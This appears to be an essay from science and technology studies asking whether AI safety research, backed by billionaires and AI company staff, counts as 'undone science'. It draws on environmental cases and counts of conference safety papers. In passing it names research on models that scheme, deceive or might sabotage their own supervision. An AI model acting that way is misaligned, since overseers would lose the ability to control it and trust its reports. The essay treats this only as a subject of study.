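# Is AI safety "undone science" when billionaires and AI company staff support it?

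## What undone science means and how the question arises for AI

Undone science is research that social movements or civil society groups think would benefit the public but that the people who control research leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored. The term comes from science and technology studies, the social science of how research happens and who shapes it. Many of the best-documented cases concern environmental health, where residents or campaigners want to know what a pollutant does and find that nobody has studied it. Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seems to be a candidate too, since its supporters also describe it as neglected. But some of those supporters are billionaires, and others work for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Whether the concept still applies depends partly on what it was meant to explain.

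### Origin and definition

Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002), in *Science Studies and Activism*, introduced the term "undone science" while urging scholars of science to study projects that never began as well as controversies and discoveries. They raised the possibility that the research portfolio of a field, or even of a whole society, could be systematically skewed by cultural blinders, the exclusion of affected groups from science policy, or the momentum of work already under way. Using green chemistry as one example, they argued that economic and practical pressures had shaped twentieth-century chemistry more than the structure of matter had. Chemists could replace some hazardous solvents, such as toluene, with water or ethyl lactate, but almost nobody outside a tiny community knew this. They also conceded a problem that the concept still has: no formula gives the correct balance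 among research goals, so nobody can prove conclusively that a portfolio is out of balance.

The sociologist David Hess, one of the four, developed the idea further in his 2007 book *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*. In *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, an overview of his own work, Hess says one of the book's central arguments is that social movements help generate science and technology as well as oppose them. Undone science refers to cases where a movement wants knowledge that does not yet exist.

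*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon, Hess and colleagues, 2010) gave the fullest early definition of the term. It applied the term to areas of research that are unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored, but that social movements and other civil society organizations identify as having potentially broad social benefit. By this definition, an unanswered question counts as undone science only if someone in civil society has asked for the answer and the answer could benefit people beyond those who asked.

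Frickel and colleagues also explain why such gaps arise without anyone planning them. Elites set the agendas of both public and private funders. Research has become complex, expensive and dependent on technology, so a group that funders ignore can seldom do the work itself. Over time, the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups come to shape what scientists study. When a movement then challenges an industry or a government over a policy, it discovers that it lacks the evidence it needs, because nobody with money had a reason to produce it.

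Frickel and colleagues describe this only as a tendency. Funders differ from one another, elites disagree, scientists keep some independence, and some projects need no outside grant. Even after the research is done, the results may carry a stigma, and the scientists who produced them may lose standing among their colleagues.

### The bucket case

People who live near refineries and chemical plants have experienced every step of this. In August 1994, the Unocal refinery at Rodeo, California, began leaking a toxic processing solution. The wind carried it over nearby Crockett while workers followed instructions to hose down the unit and keep it running. Residents developed sore throats, nausea, headaches and dizziness that worsened over the next two weeks, according to *Citizen Engineers at the Fenceline* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. At about that time, a California engineering firm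 designed a cheap air sampler that untrained people could operate, and Communities for a Better Environment, an Oakland non-profit, adapted it for wide use.

Ottinger (2010), in *Buckets of Resistance*, studied what happened when residents of Norco, Louisiana, began using the bucket air sampler. Some homes in the town's African American Diamond subdivision stood fifty feet from a Shell Chemical plant. Residents there believed the plant's emissions were making them ill and wanted Shell to buy them out. The sampler is a five-gallon plastic bucket with a bag of non-reactive plastic inside. A hand-held vacuum cleaner pumps air out of the bucket, which draws outside air through a steel inlet into the bag. After a few minutes, the user removes the bag and sends it to a laboratory. The Louisiana Bucket Brigade, a non-profit that trained residents, told them to take a sample when they rated the smell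 at seven or more on a scale of one to ten.

The residents wanted to know how bad the air became at its worst, during flaring, start-ups and accidents. Routine state monitoring could not show this. The Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality collected air in steel canisters over 24 hours, one day in every six, and used the results to check compliance with standards for about 100 chemicals, each set as an eight-hour or annual average. Averages were used because scientists tend to think of cancer as an effect of long exposure, but they hide short peaks. In otherwise clean air, a six-minute plume at 50 times a chemical's permitted average would bring a 24-hour sample to only about a fifth of that average. It would barely change the annual average, and if it came on one of the five days without a sample, it would not appear in the routine record at all. Some state stations also took samples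 lasting a few seconds when pollution jumped, but the department never compared those with the standards.

Regulators were willing to consider residents' bucket samples because both groups had their air analyzed by the same federal reference method, TO-15, even though they collected it in different containers. Regulators did not dispute the laboratory's numbers, but they worried that the plastic bags carried chemical residues, or that residents had sampled too close to a cigarette or an idling car. The shared method also allowed a laboratory of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test bucket samples, and the agency's regional office approved a quality plan for using buckets in one California county. Activists took the phrase "EPA-approved" from that rather narrow approval. In 1998 a single bucket sample from Norco, high in methyl ethyl ketone, prompted environmental agencies to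 take their own measurements, which confirmed the result and traced it to a leak at Shell Chemical. Activists told Ottinger that regulators almost never acted when residents complained of smells but had no numbers.

The averaging standards had the opposite effect. Activists compared their few-minute air samples directly with the state limits, announcing in 2001, for instance, that benzene near a refinery in New Sarpy had reached 29 times the legal limit. Jim Hazlett, who was in charge of monitoring toxic air pollutants for the state, rejected the comparison: "You can't really take that data and apply it to an ambient air standard." He was right that a reading of a few minutes cannot show that an annual average is too high. But the residents were asking whether repeated short peaks damage health, and he dismissed that question without addressing it. Regulators would treat a high bucket reading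 as a reason to look for a leak, but not as evidence about whether the air was safe to breathe.

Shell and a neighboring refinery later sponsored a large monitoring program in Norco, arguably because of the residents' campaign. It copied the state's 24-hour method, and company officials declared that the town's air met state standards. The program produced data that few such communities have, but the data did not show the effects of spikes. Residents could hardly have responded with similar monitoring of their own, because the official protocol cost more than even a well-funded environmental justice group could afford, and adopting it would have meant conceding that only averages matter.

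Ottinger volunteered for the Louisiana Bucket Brigade while studying it and spoke with only about five regulators, so she saw the dispute mostly from the activists' side. But her main point rests on averaging periods that anyone can check in the state's published standards. Her study does not settle whether the spikes made anyone ill, as the residents claimed.

Louisiana has since made this kind of sampling riskier. Under a 2024 state law, community groups face civil penalties if they collect, use or publish air data in breach of its requirements, according to Public Citizen's *Rise St. James v. Burdette*, a summary by lawyers for six groups challenging the law. The groups sued in May 2025, partly on free-speech grounds. The state argued in a brief that it may decide what air-quality evidence to admit in enforcement proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Defends Law Limiting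 Community Air Pollution Monitors* (2025). Alexander (2026), in *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air*, reported that industry groups helped draft the law, and that a woman who had been sampling the air in her yard, a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks, stopped after it passed. Ten of the state's heaviest air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. The state did not measure ethylene oxide, chloroprene or formaldehyde, although researchers attribute most of the cancer risk in the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans to those three chemicals.

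### The chlorine dispute

Jeff Howard, one of Frickel's co-authors, used a dispute around the Great Lakes in the early 1990s to show how a way of regulating can determine which research looks necessary. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a body that advises the US and Canadian governments, called for a "chlorine sunset," in which industry would give up most major uses of chlorine. They argued that chlorinated chemicals such as DDT and PCBs had so often turned out to be persistent and toxic that regulators should presume the entire class of thousands to be dangerous and leave companies to prove the exceptions. Industry and both governments kept to the existing approach, which restricts each chemical only once there is evidence that it is harmful. Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry body, argued that a product's effects in the environment depend on its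 own physical and chemical properties, so judging the whole class together was not science.

Howard found that each approach supports some research and leaves a related line of research undone. Frickel and colleagues call these pairs "dyads", though "done/undone pairs" is plainer.

| Way of regulating | Research it supports | Research it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| One chemical at a time (in force) | Government identifies unsafe chlorinated chemicals case by case | Systematic identification of unsafe chlorinated chemicals |
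| One chemical at a time (in force) | Industry systematically develops chlorinated chemicals | Systematic development of alternatives without chlorine |
| The whole class at once (proposed) | Industry systematically develops alternatives without chlorine | Case-by-case identification of chlorinated chemicals that are both essential and safe |

When research is viewed in pairs, the complaint is about where money and talent went. Chemistry had plenty of both, but devoted them for a century to a very successful research program on chlorine, while alternatives went unstudied. Even a source at the Commission who opposed the phase-out conceded to Howard that the world could live without chlorine, but thought it would not happen because history had gone the other way. Such gaps can also go unnoticed. Under chemical-by-chemical regulation, nobody had to announce that alternatives would go unstudied,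 and it took challengers with a different idea of regulation to point this out. The challengers were open about the gap in their own scheme, which left industry to make the case for any chlorinated chemical worth keeping. They expected the profit motive to ensure that it did.

The table also contains research of two very different degrees of difficulty. Chemists could have developed alternatives to chlorine, given money and enough people. Systematically identifying every unsafe chlorinated chemical would be much harder, because it would cover tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of industrial substances, by-products and breakdown products, all interacting with one another and with living things. Supporters of the phase-out held that neither the resources nor the methods existed for this, and Howard calls such work "undoable science".

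Calls for undoable science can backfire. Frickel and colleagues argue that demanding more safety tests on individual chemicals in practice supports a system of regulation that can never fill the gap in safety data, while new chemicals keep arriving. How far this holds depends on how feasible the testing is, and Howard took his judgment of that largely from one side of the dispute. Better testing methods could also turn undoable research into research that is merely undone. The phase-out campaign faded in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty did ban twelve persistent pollutants, all chlorinated compounds, but it based each ban on evidence about that compound.

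### Nonknowledge and negative knowledge

Greenpeace and the chemical industry disagreed about whether the lack of research on alternatives to chlorine was a gap worth filling. Frickel and colleagues describe such disagreements using two terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge is a known gap that a group thinks worth filling, and negative knowledge is knowledge that a group considers dangerous or not worth pursuing. Alternatives to chlorine were nonknowledge to Greenpeace but negative knowledge to the industry, which regarded chlorine chemistry as technologically and economically inevitable. One industry supporter dismissed the idea as a covert wish to return to a pre-industrial Eden. Similarly, residents of Norco wanted somebody to study the health effects of pollution spikes, but the state's monitoring gave nobody a reason to do so.

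Movements also have their own negative knowledge. Greenpeace wanted less research on chlorinated chemicals, animal rights groups want to end certain experiments, and other campaigners have sought moratoria on research into weapons, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Movements sometimes deter research without cutting its funding. Joanna Kempner, another of the co-authors, interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. One was willing to experiment on mice and fruit flies but not on primates, for fear of attracting activists. A movement may therefore demand some research while demanding that other research slow down or stop, and both demands are part of the same politics.

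### Three kinds of AI research

Arguments about undone science in AI involve three bodies of work, and people disagree about which is starved and which is overfed.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs, solve harder problems, and work longer without help. Companies sell the results, so it has the most obvious commercial sponsor. If we pair "done" science with "undone" science, as in the chlorine dispute, capabilities research is the natural candidate for the "done" half.

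AI safety research, in the narrower sense, aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Many in the field fear that more capable systems will pursue their own goals with little supervision, and that those goals will conflict with human interests. Some researchers work on theory. Others test existing models for dangerous abilities, or work on interpretability, which means studying a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. Others work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In one proposal, an AI system defends its answer against another system's challenges while a person judges the debate.

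Present-harms research deals with damage that AI already does, such as algorithmic discrimination, misinformation, privacy breaches and harm to users. Much of it is called AI ethics. Its researchers audit systems in use, measure how they treat different groups of people, and propose rules for the companies and public bodies that deploy them.

Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions. The broadest includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from bias and privacy violations to catastrophe. The second includes only research on catastrophic harms, chiefly from future systems, and they find that researchers often work with this definition even when they profess the broad one. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude much of the field's philosophy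 and some of its policy work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition. They argue that it explains what the field's varied topics have in common, and that it would direct effort to harms on their merits and bring experts on social harms into policy discussions that now tend to leave them out.

The definition of AI safety affects any claim that it is neglected. Under the broad definition, work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms belong to one field, so a dispute over which deserves more money is about priorities within that field, and a grant "for AI safety" could fund either. Under the narrow definition, the two are separate and can compete, so one might go undone while the other prospers. People who call AI safety neglected usually mean the narrow definition, and so do people who complain about its rich backers.

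Those backers set AI safety apart from the Norco case. Woodhouse and colleagues observed that research often goes undone because no group has both money and an interest in it. The residents of the Diamond subdivision had the interest but little money. AI safety research has champions, meaning people and organizations that press for a neglected line of work, and some of them have a great deal of money while others work at the leading AI companies. The 2010 definition requires movements or civil society organizations to identify the gap. It sets no limit on their wealth or influence, though nearly all the examples feature people short of both. Can research still be undone science if its champions are rich, or draw their salaries from the industry whose products alarm them?

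## Whether undone science requires champions without power

A sceptic could answer no, with a short argument:

1. The champions of undone science are marginalized groups.
2. The champions of AI safety research are not marginalized.
3. So AI safety research is not undone science.

The conclusion follows only if the first line states a marginality condition, meaning that the champions of undone science must lack power over the research agenda. If the line only reports that most champions so far have been marginalized, AI safety could be an unusual case of undone science, just as a rich hiker who has been lost for a week is hungry even though most people who go hungry are poor.

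The word "marginalized" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. It can mean having little standing in society, as with people who are poor or whom officials ignore, or having little influence over a particular decision, such as what a laboratory will study next year. The residents of Norco were marginalized in both senses, so their case gives no reason to separate the two. A billionaire who cannot persuade a company to study something is marginalized only in the second sense.

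### What the founding texts require

Frickel and colleagues' definition of undone science does not require its champions to lack power, though they come close to saying so. They start from Hess's interest in missing knowledge that would have helped a movement confront an industrial or political elite. The challengers accuse that elite of backing policies that fail to benefit either society and the environment in general or historically disempowered groups. The opponent is therefore powerful, but the beneficiaries may be everyone, and the challengers need only be a movement or a civil society organization.

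Frickel and colleagues also allow that divisions among elites can leave room for research that movements want. If some elites can help get undone science done, then having a rich supporter does not disqualify a topic from being undone science. But in that case the elites are helping with research that a movement has already asked for, and the 2010 paper does not discuss a rich champion who asks for research alone.

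The dispute over chlorine offers a closer parallel. Frickel and colleagues call Greenpeace "marginalized", but they call the International Joint Commission, whose advice on chlorine the U.S. and Canadian governments had declined, "prominent but marginalized". A defender of the marginality condition could argue that they mentioned the commission's marginality because it mattered. It may have mattered, but the commission had an official position and a public platform, so "marginalized" must have referred to its lack of influence over the decision rather than its standing in society.

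The best textual support for requiring champions without power comes from Hess's 2016 book, *Undone Science*. *Science as Social Struggle*, Raza's review of the book, quotes Hess calling undone science "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality". Hess adds that those relations show in what funders treat as important. On this account, a gap with no imbalance of power behind it, such as a question that a well-funded field has not got round to, would not count as undone science. But the passage concerns where a gap comes from, and it leaves open who may complain about it. If funders neglect a disease that mostly affects poor people, and a rich surgeon campaigns for research on it, the gap still arose from inequality.

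Hess uses similarly mixed language when he summarizes his own work. He describes scientists and regulators becoming more responsive to people in "subordinate positions in the social structure", among whom he includes users, patients and non-governmental organizations as well as historically excluded groups. But a patient may be a banker, and a non-governmental organization may have a large endowment. On the same page he says his term "mobilized publics" covers doctors, engineers, entrepreneurs, inventors and religious reform movements.

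Later definitions do not mention social rank either. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, a 2021 article, quotes one in which "counterpublics" (groups organized around a view at odds with the dominant one) try to document the risks of a technology or an industrial process and find that the research is missing or badly underfunded. The article adds that there is often far more industry-funded research supporting the technology's safety. Hess (2022), in *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, refers to actors who "mobilize in the public interest" and find little or no research to support their concerns. Both definitions put the champions in opposition to something, but neither rules out rich champions.

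A plainer reason not to read too much into the early cases is that three of the four studies in the 2010 paper concern environmental health. Frickel and colleagues say they cannot settle whether their findings apply to other fields of research. People who live beside chemical plants are seldom wealthy, because of where factories are built and who can afford to move away, so studies of pollution will find champions who are not wealthy. The paper's list of precedents also contains an exception. It describes Marx's attempt to build an alternative to mainstream economics as an early exploration of undone science, and Marx lived for years on money from Friedrich Engels, who worked in, and later part-owned, a cotton business in Manchester.

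### Research that activists stop

In one of the paper's four studies, the people with prestige wanted to do the research and members of the public stopped them. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 people by telephone in 2002 and 2003, drawn from neuroscience, microbiology, sociology, industrial and organizational psychology, and drug and alcohol research. They asked about "forbidden knowledge", meaning research that scientists decide not to do because it is taboo, too contentious or politically sensitive.

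Official rules were only part of what held the researchers back. More often they described unwritten limits, which they had discovered when somebody attacked their own work or a colleague's. Others then heard the story as a warning. Researchers who used animals described colleagues who had received threatening letters and razor blades in envelopes, and activists who waited outside scientists' homes. One researcher would not talk until the interviewer had proved which institution she came from, in case she was an activist preparing to storm the building.

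Movements could also deter research without threatening anyone. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials of "controlled drinking", in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation. They said Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence that such trials had become taboo. Other researchers were very reluctant to study the health benefits of handing out clean needles or of providing free condoms in schools, because they expected trouble from opponents of those programs.

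These researchers belonged to an elite by most measures, and the people who deterred them controlled no research budgets. Frickel and colleagues still present the study under the heading "Movements as Sources of Undone Science", so they were evidently willing to apply the term to research whose potential champions were established scientists. This stretches their own definition, because they name no movement or civil society group that was asking for trials of controlled drinking. A stricter reader might call those trials suppressed research instead. Under either label, a person's social rank was a poor guide to whether they could get a given study done.

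The interviews cannot show how much research went undone in this way. Kempner and her colleagues chose the fields to capture the range of experiences, not how common they were, and scientists may prefer to blame activists for a study that never happened rather than admit that the idea was weak. Frickel and colleagues are also ambivalent about the pressure the researchers described. It may give excluded groups a voice in decisions about research, but it often works through private fear, without public discussion.

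### Challengers with rich allies

Hess's later work no longer relies on dividing society into the powerful and the powerless. *Social Movements and Energy Democracy* (Hess 2018) defines social movements as mobilizations by challengers, who want systemic change in a particular field, such as an industry or an area of policy, and meet resistance from the incumbents who dominate it. Civil society organizations often form the core of a movement, but people from government and industry can be important members of its coalition. In this scheme, power is specific to a field, so a large bank that is an incumbent in finance may be a newcomer in electricity.

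Hess illustrates the point with solar power in the United States. Utilities tried to restrict or end net metering, which credits households for surplus solar power they send to the grid. Meanwhile, new arrangements let outside companies own the panels on a customer's roof, and big financial and technology firms invested heavily because they saw an opportunity. These firms gave the challengers what Hess calls countervailing industrial power. Some utilities, such as Green Mountain Power, broke with the others and adopted the new model. Raza cites another of Hess's examples, Iceland Foods, which used public hostility to genetically modified "Frankenfoods" to market alternatives. None of these companies was powerless, and at least some joined in to make money.

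In the 2016 book, Hess builds such allies into the theory. He studies "industrial transition movements", which he describes as mobilized counterpublics of "activists, advocates, entrepreneurs, and other agents of change". They may want to end an industrial process, develop an alternative, change how an industry is organized, or widen access to its products, and Hess associates a different type of undone science with each aim. In every case, undone science is a systematically produced absence of knowledge that a mobilized public thinks could help it achieve its goals. One of the three ways Hess names to overcome incumbents' resistance is to find allies in neighboring industries. It would be odd to recommend powerful allies to a movement and then say that its research no longer counts as undone science once it has them. *Undone Science and Social Movements* (Hess 2022), a review of the concept,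 describes the same change of focus, from the individual layperson to mobilized publics and from single pieces of knowledge to whole research fields and their relations with the rest of society.

Still, Hess's examples fall short of what the AI case would need. Environmental and consumer organizations were already part of the solar coalition, so the rich firms were not its only champions. The firms contributed investment and political weight, and Hess does not report that they called for any neglected research. Under his theory, a coalition with rich members can identify undone science, but he does not claim that a rich person's wishes are enough.

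Hess also narrowed the concept. In the 2018 article, he writes that undone science occurs when incumbents attempt to block research on topics that matter to a movement. Frickel and colleagues required no such attempt, since a gap could arise from habit and unexamined assumptions. Hess's study of smart meters compares three kinds of groups that opposed wireless electricity meters in the United States: grassroots networks, privacy organizations, and organizations that wanted less exposure to electromagnetic fields. Some of their statements about the science identified uncontroversial topics for future research, while others pointed to a deeper problem of undone science. Hess asks when incumbents respond positively and when they resist, and, as in the 2018 article, he links undone science with resistance. If he is right, incumbents' reaction to a request for research is better evidence of undone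 science than the wealth of the people making it.

Requiring deliberate blocking is too strict, however, because nobody needed to block research on alternatives to chlorine before anyone had proposed it. It makes more sense to treat an attempt to block research as strong evidence that a gap is not accidental.

Raza objects, from the other direction, that Hess takes capitalism for granted as a background condition when it marginalizes whatever is unprofitable. Someone who shares this view might distrust any account that counts entrepreneurs as challengers. But the objection concerns the causes of neglect, and a person can profit from an economic system while seeing correctly what it neglects, as Engels did.

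### Powerful over what?

The second premise, that AI safety's champions are not marginalized, is obviously true of their place in society. A billionaire has access to politicians, journalists and lawyers that the residents of Norco never had. But the marginality condition concerns power over the research agenda, and since there is more than one agenda, the champions could have power over one and not another.

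A rich donor can pay outside researchers to study AI, support students, found an institute and publicize the results, but cannot make an AI company assign its scientists to a question, reserve its computers for the work, hand over an unreleased model for study, or delay a product until the answer arrives. The company's managers make those decisions unless a government intervenes. Similarly, a billionaire could have bought the residents of Norco all the air monitors they wanted, but the state would still have compared the results with annual averages.

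The same question applies to people who work for AI companies. An employee may have no say in the research budget, but a chief executive who calls for safety research may be able to assign people to it. If the executive could do so and does not, the work remains undone because of the executive's own choice, and it would be strange to treat that person as its frustrated champion.

Donors still have power. A person who funds much of a small field can decide which questions its researchers study, and those researchers may find it hard to refuse. Groups with other worries about AI may find their own questions left unstudied. So the second premise can be true of the agenda within AI safety research and false of the agenda within AI companies. The argument works only if the champions have power over the particular research they say is missing.

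Part of the marginality condition still holds, because it follows from the word "undone". People who fully control a piece of research can order it without campaigning for it. If they have not ordered it, either they do not want it enough or it cannot be done. This weaker condition requires only that the champions cannot get enough of the work done by their own decision. They need not be poor or excluded. Wealth then matters as evidence, because the more of the missing work money can buy, the harder it is for rich champions to explain why it is still missing.

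### What the marginality condition keeps out

Dropping the stronger condition weakens the concept, because powerful groups could then identify undone science too. Every well-funded lobby would like more research that suits it. A trade association can always find a question that public funders have ignored and claim that the answer would benefit society. It could then use the term as freely as the residents of Norco, and gain some of the sympathy that people feel for them. The concept was supposed to explain why missing knowledge so often turns out to be knowledge that would have helped people without money, and it can't explain that if everyone has undone science.

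If champions need not lack power, the definition of undone science has few safeguards against influential groups using it to get the research they want. It requires a potentially broad benefit, but the champions themselves claim that the benefit is broad, as lobbies usually do. Nobody can check that claim against the correct balance of research because, as Woodhouse and colleagues conceded, there is no formula for it. Requiring civil society to identify the gap helps little, since a rich backer can fund organizations that then identify the gap the backer had in mind. A champion's lack of power is fairly easy to observe by comparison, and it is a rough sign that a request is not just another exercise of influence.

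A lack of power among its champions is an unreliable sign that research is needed, because powerless people can ask for useless research and powerful people can ask for research that everyone needs. Testing the request directly would be better, if there are tests that a lobby cannot easily pass.

### Three thought experiments

Three other conditions could replace the marginality condition. Research might count as undone science when leaving it undone serves the people who control research, when its findings would threaten them, or when its benefits would be broad. The table applies all four conditions to three invented cases.

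| Case | Champion lacks power? | Gap serves those who control research? | Findings would threaten them? | Broad benefit? | Undone science? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billionaire wants research on her rare disease | No | Only by sparing them unprofitable work | No | Yes, if it helps other patients | Yes, until someone funds enough of it |
| A firm funds research to cast doubt on a proven harm | No | The firm can say so | The firm can say so | No | No |
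| A poor community asks for research that already exists | Yes | There is no gap | There is no gap | Yes | No |

Scholars already count research on rare diseases, such as the billionaire's, as undone science. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, a 2012 article on civil society and technology, gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected until patient associations drew attention to them. The article also notes that research may go undone simply because it is unprofitable. If a clinical trial counts as undone science when an association with no money asks for it, it still counts when one of the patients is rich. The trial's results would not threaten anyone, so a threat to the powerful cannot be a requirement for undone science.

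The billionaire is one patient, not a movement, so the trial counts as undone science because the association wants it too. If she wanted a treatment for a mutation that nobody else has, the benefit would be private and the research would not be undone science. Since rare diseases affect few people by definition, "broad" has to mean that people with no connection to the champion would also benefit, rather than that a large number would.

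In the second case, scientists have shown that a firm's product causes cancer, and the firm pays an institute to look for other explanations. Frickel and colleagues point to historical work on industries that paid for contrarian research to create a public controversy. If public health agencies refuse to contribute, the firm can reply that the agencies control research, that the gap protects their regulations, and that the findings would embarrass them. Anyone who decides who "the powerful" are can reverse the first two tests this way.

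The marginality condition excludes the firm, but for the wrong reason. Suppose the same request came from workers in a poor town whose only large employer is the firm's factory. They have little power, so they would meet the condition, but the research would be no better. The problem with the request is that scientists have already answered the question and the research is meant to obscure the answer. It therefore helps to ask champions, rich or poor, whether they would want unfavorable results published.

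In the third case, a poor community asks whether a chemical in its water is dangerous, unaware that toxicologists settled this years ago. The case meets the marginality condition and the test of broad benefit, but it isn't undone science because the research already exists. The community needs someone to explain the findings and probably someone to clean the water.

Small changes to this case would change the verdict. If the existing study answers a slightly different question, the research the community wants is still undone. In Norco, for example, residents asked about peaks and officials gave them averages. Or a company may have done the right study and kept it secret. Frickel and colleagues mention trade secrets and classified research as ways in which industry and government make knowledge invisible. The community still lacks its answer, but the remedy is disclosure rather than a new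 grant. This difference matters in any field where companies do much of the research.

The marginality condition gives the right answer only for the firm. The broad-benefit condition gives the right answer for the firm and the billionaire, and also for the community if we add the requirement that the question be open. *Undone science and social movements* (2015), an earlier version of Hess's review, includes that requirement when it classifies undone science as a "known unknown".

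### Conditions for undone science

Undone science requires more than an open question with a broad benefit, because science has countless such questions and most are unanswered for ordinary reasons. Hess's remark about inequality adds one condition, that the gap be tied to how powerful people set priorities. The worry about lobbies adds another, that the call for research not come only from people with a commercial stake or from organizations that depend on them. Under the weaker version of the marginality condition, a case is stronger if the work threatens incumbents or they try to block it, but neither is required.

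These considerations yield six conditions. Most are matters of degree, and one line of research in a field may meet them while another does not.

1. The question is open. Neither published research nor research that someone is keeping secret already answers it.
2. A movement or civil society organization has asked for the research, and at least some of those asking have no commercial stake in the answer and do not depend on a rich backer for their view.
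3. The answer would benefit people with no connection to the champions, and it would be worth having even if it disappointed the champions.
4. The neglect results from the interests or assumptions of those who control the money, staff, data or equipment that the research needs. It is not just an oversight.
5. The champions cannot get enough of the research done by their own decision, however rich or prominent they are.
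6. Researchers could make real progress with methods and resources that exist or that they could reasonably obtain. Otherwise the research is undoable science.

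## Whether AI safety research is still undone

People who call AI safety research undone may mean that almost nobody does it, that it is small relative to capabilities research, or that there is too little of it for the risk. A count of papers or workers can refute the claim that almost nobody does it. Comparing safety research with capabilities research requires counting both in the same unit. Whether there is too little for the risk depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and how much of that danger further research would remove, which can't be determined by counting papers.

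Frickel and colleagues' definition of undone science also includes incomplete research, so a topic can be undone while many people work on it. But because all research is incomplete, supporters of a field that already has money and staff have to specify which part is missing.

### Growth at the main conferences

In 2026, supporters of AI safety research tried to count every safety paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to sort all 55,794 accepted papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety in the narrow sense; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

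In 2019, 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) at these conferences were about AI safety, so it was fair then to call the research almost absent. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, and 8.3% (999 of 11,979 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS papers.

Some of this growth may be relabeling. As "safety" became a popular word, researchers had more reason to put it in their abstracts, and a model that reads only abstracts can't detect whether the underlying work changed. There is also evidence that some safety research measures something other than safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

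Critics of the field have also counted its papers, with similar results. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro, covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has pushed aside concern with racism, which gave them their own reason to look for growth, but they were fairly strict about what counted. After a first screening, they had their model read each candidate again and dropped almost a third of the safety papers because safety was only a side note. The remaining papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The supporters' figure for 2025 was 6.1%.

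The two counts are not fully independent, because both relied on models from the same developer, DeepSeek, and on similar definitions. Silva and Oduro tested their labels against those of a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, but matched less reliably on which papers were only marginally concerned with either. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction is much less so. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which grouped more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences by topic, also supports that direction, reporting that safety and robustness topics grew fastest.

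### Topics that remain rare

The growth has been very uneven across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about alignment training (training models to behave as people intend), 298 about making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, and 286 about red-teaming (attacking models to find out how they can go wrong). Those four topics account for 73% of the total. Only 26 papers are about policy and governance, 9 about control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users), 3 about biological risks, and 2 about AI welfare (whether AI systems can themselves be harmed).

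Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers they examined, or about 1.3%, covered control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. They point out that the field cites catastrophic risks to make its public case but hardly addresses them in its peer-reviewed research. In the three-conference count, the same four topics account for 101 papers, or about 4%.

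So "almost absent" may still be true of some topics, including some that most worry the field's supporters. But the small numbers may understate how much research exists. Each paper could have only one main topic, so a paper on supervising a deceptive model might count as monitoring or scalable oversight rather than deception. People who write about governance seldom submit to machine-learning conferences. Neither team counted workshops, preprints, company reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears. For example, companies often publish tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents that accompany a new model.

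The popular topics also have commercial uses. A company selling a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and resist abuse, even if no one there worries about catastrophe. The company has less reason to find out whether the chatbot would sabotage its own supervision. If this explains part of the pattern, safety research could keep growing while the rare topics stay about as rare as they are now.

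### How far the field depends on its champions

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of safety papers for ties to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, including the leading AI companies. An author's affiliation or a line in the acknowledgments counted as a tie. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be retrieved had one. The number of papers with a tie grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

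In 2019, the field's champions were involved in more than half of a tiny safety literature. By 2026, the conferences would have had a substantial one even without the 150 papers involving these champions, since safety would still have made up about 7% of the papers accepted that year. Rich donors remain important to the papers that do have ties (Open Philanthropy, the most frequent funder, is acknowledged in 120 papers across all years), but most authors now seem to work without their support.

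The search missed some ties because it covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments. The compilers estimate that they overlooked about a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 share from 16% to perhaps 17 or 18%. Other kinds of influence are harder to detect. A university researcher with no safety grant may still be working on a problem that a safety organization defined, using a method it published. Nobody has shown whether the outsiders work on the rare topics or mostly add to the popular ones.

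AI safety's champions appear to have succeeded in getting other scientists to take up their questions, so they can no longer describe the whole field as undone science. They have a better case for particular topics that outsiders have not taken up.

### Why the counts differ

*Still a drop in the bucket*, a report from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimated a much lower share. It put safety at only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, even though researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety in that period and output grew by 312%.

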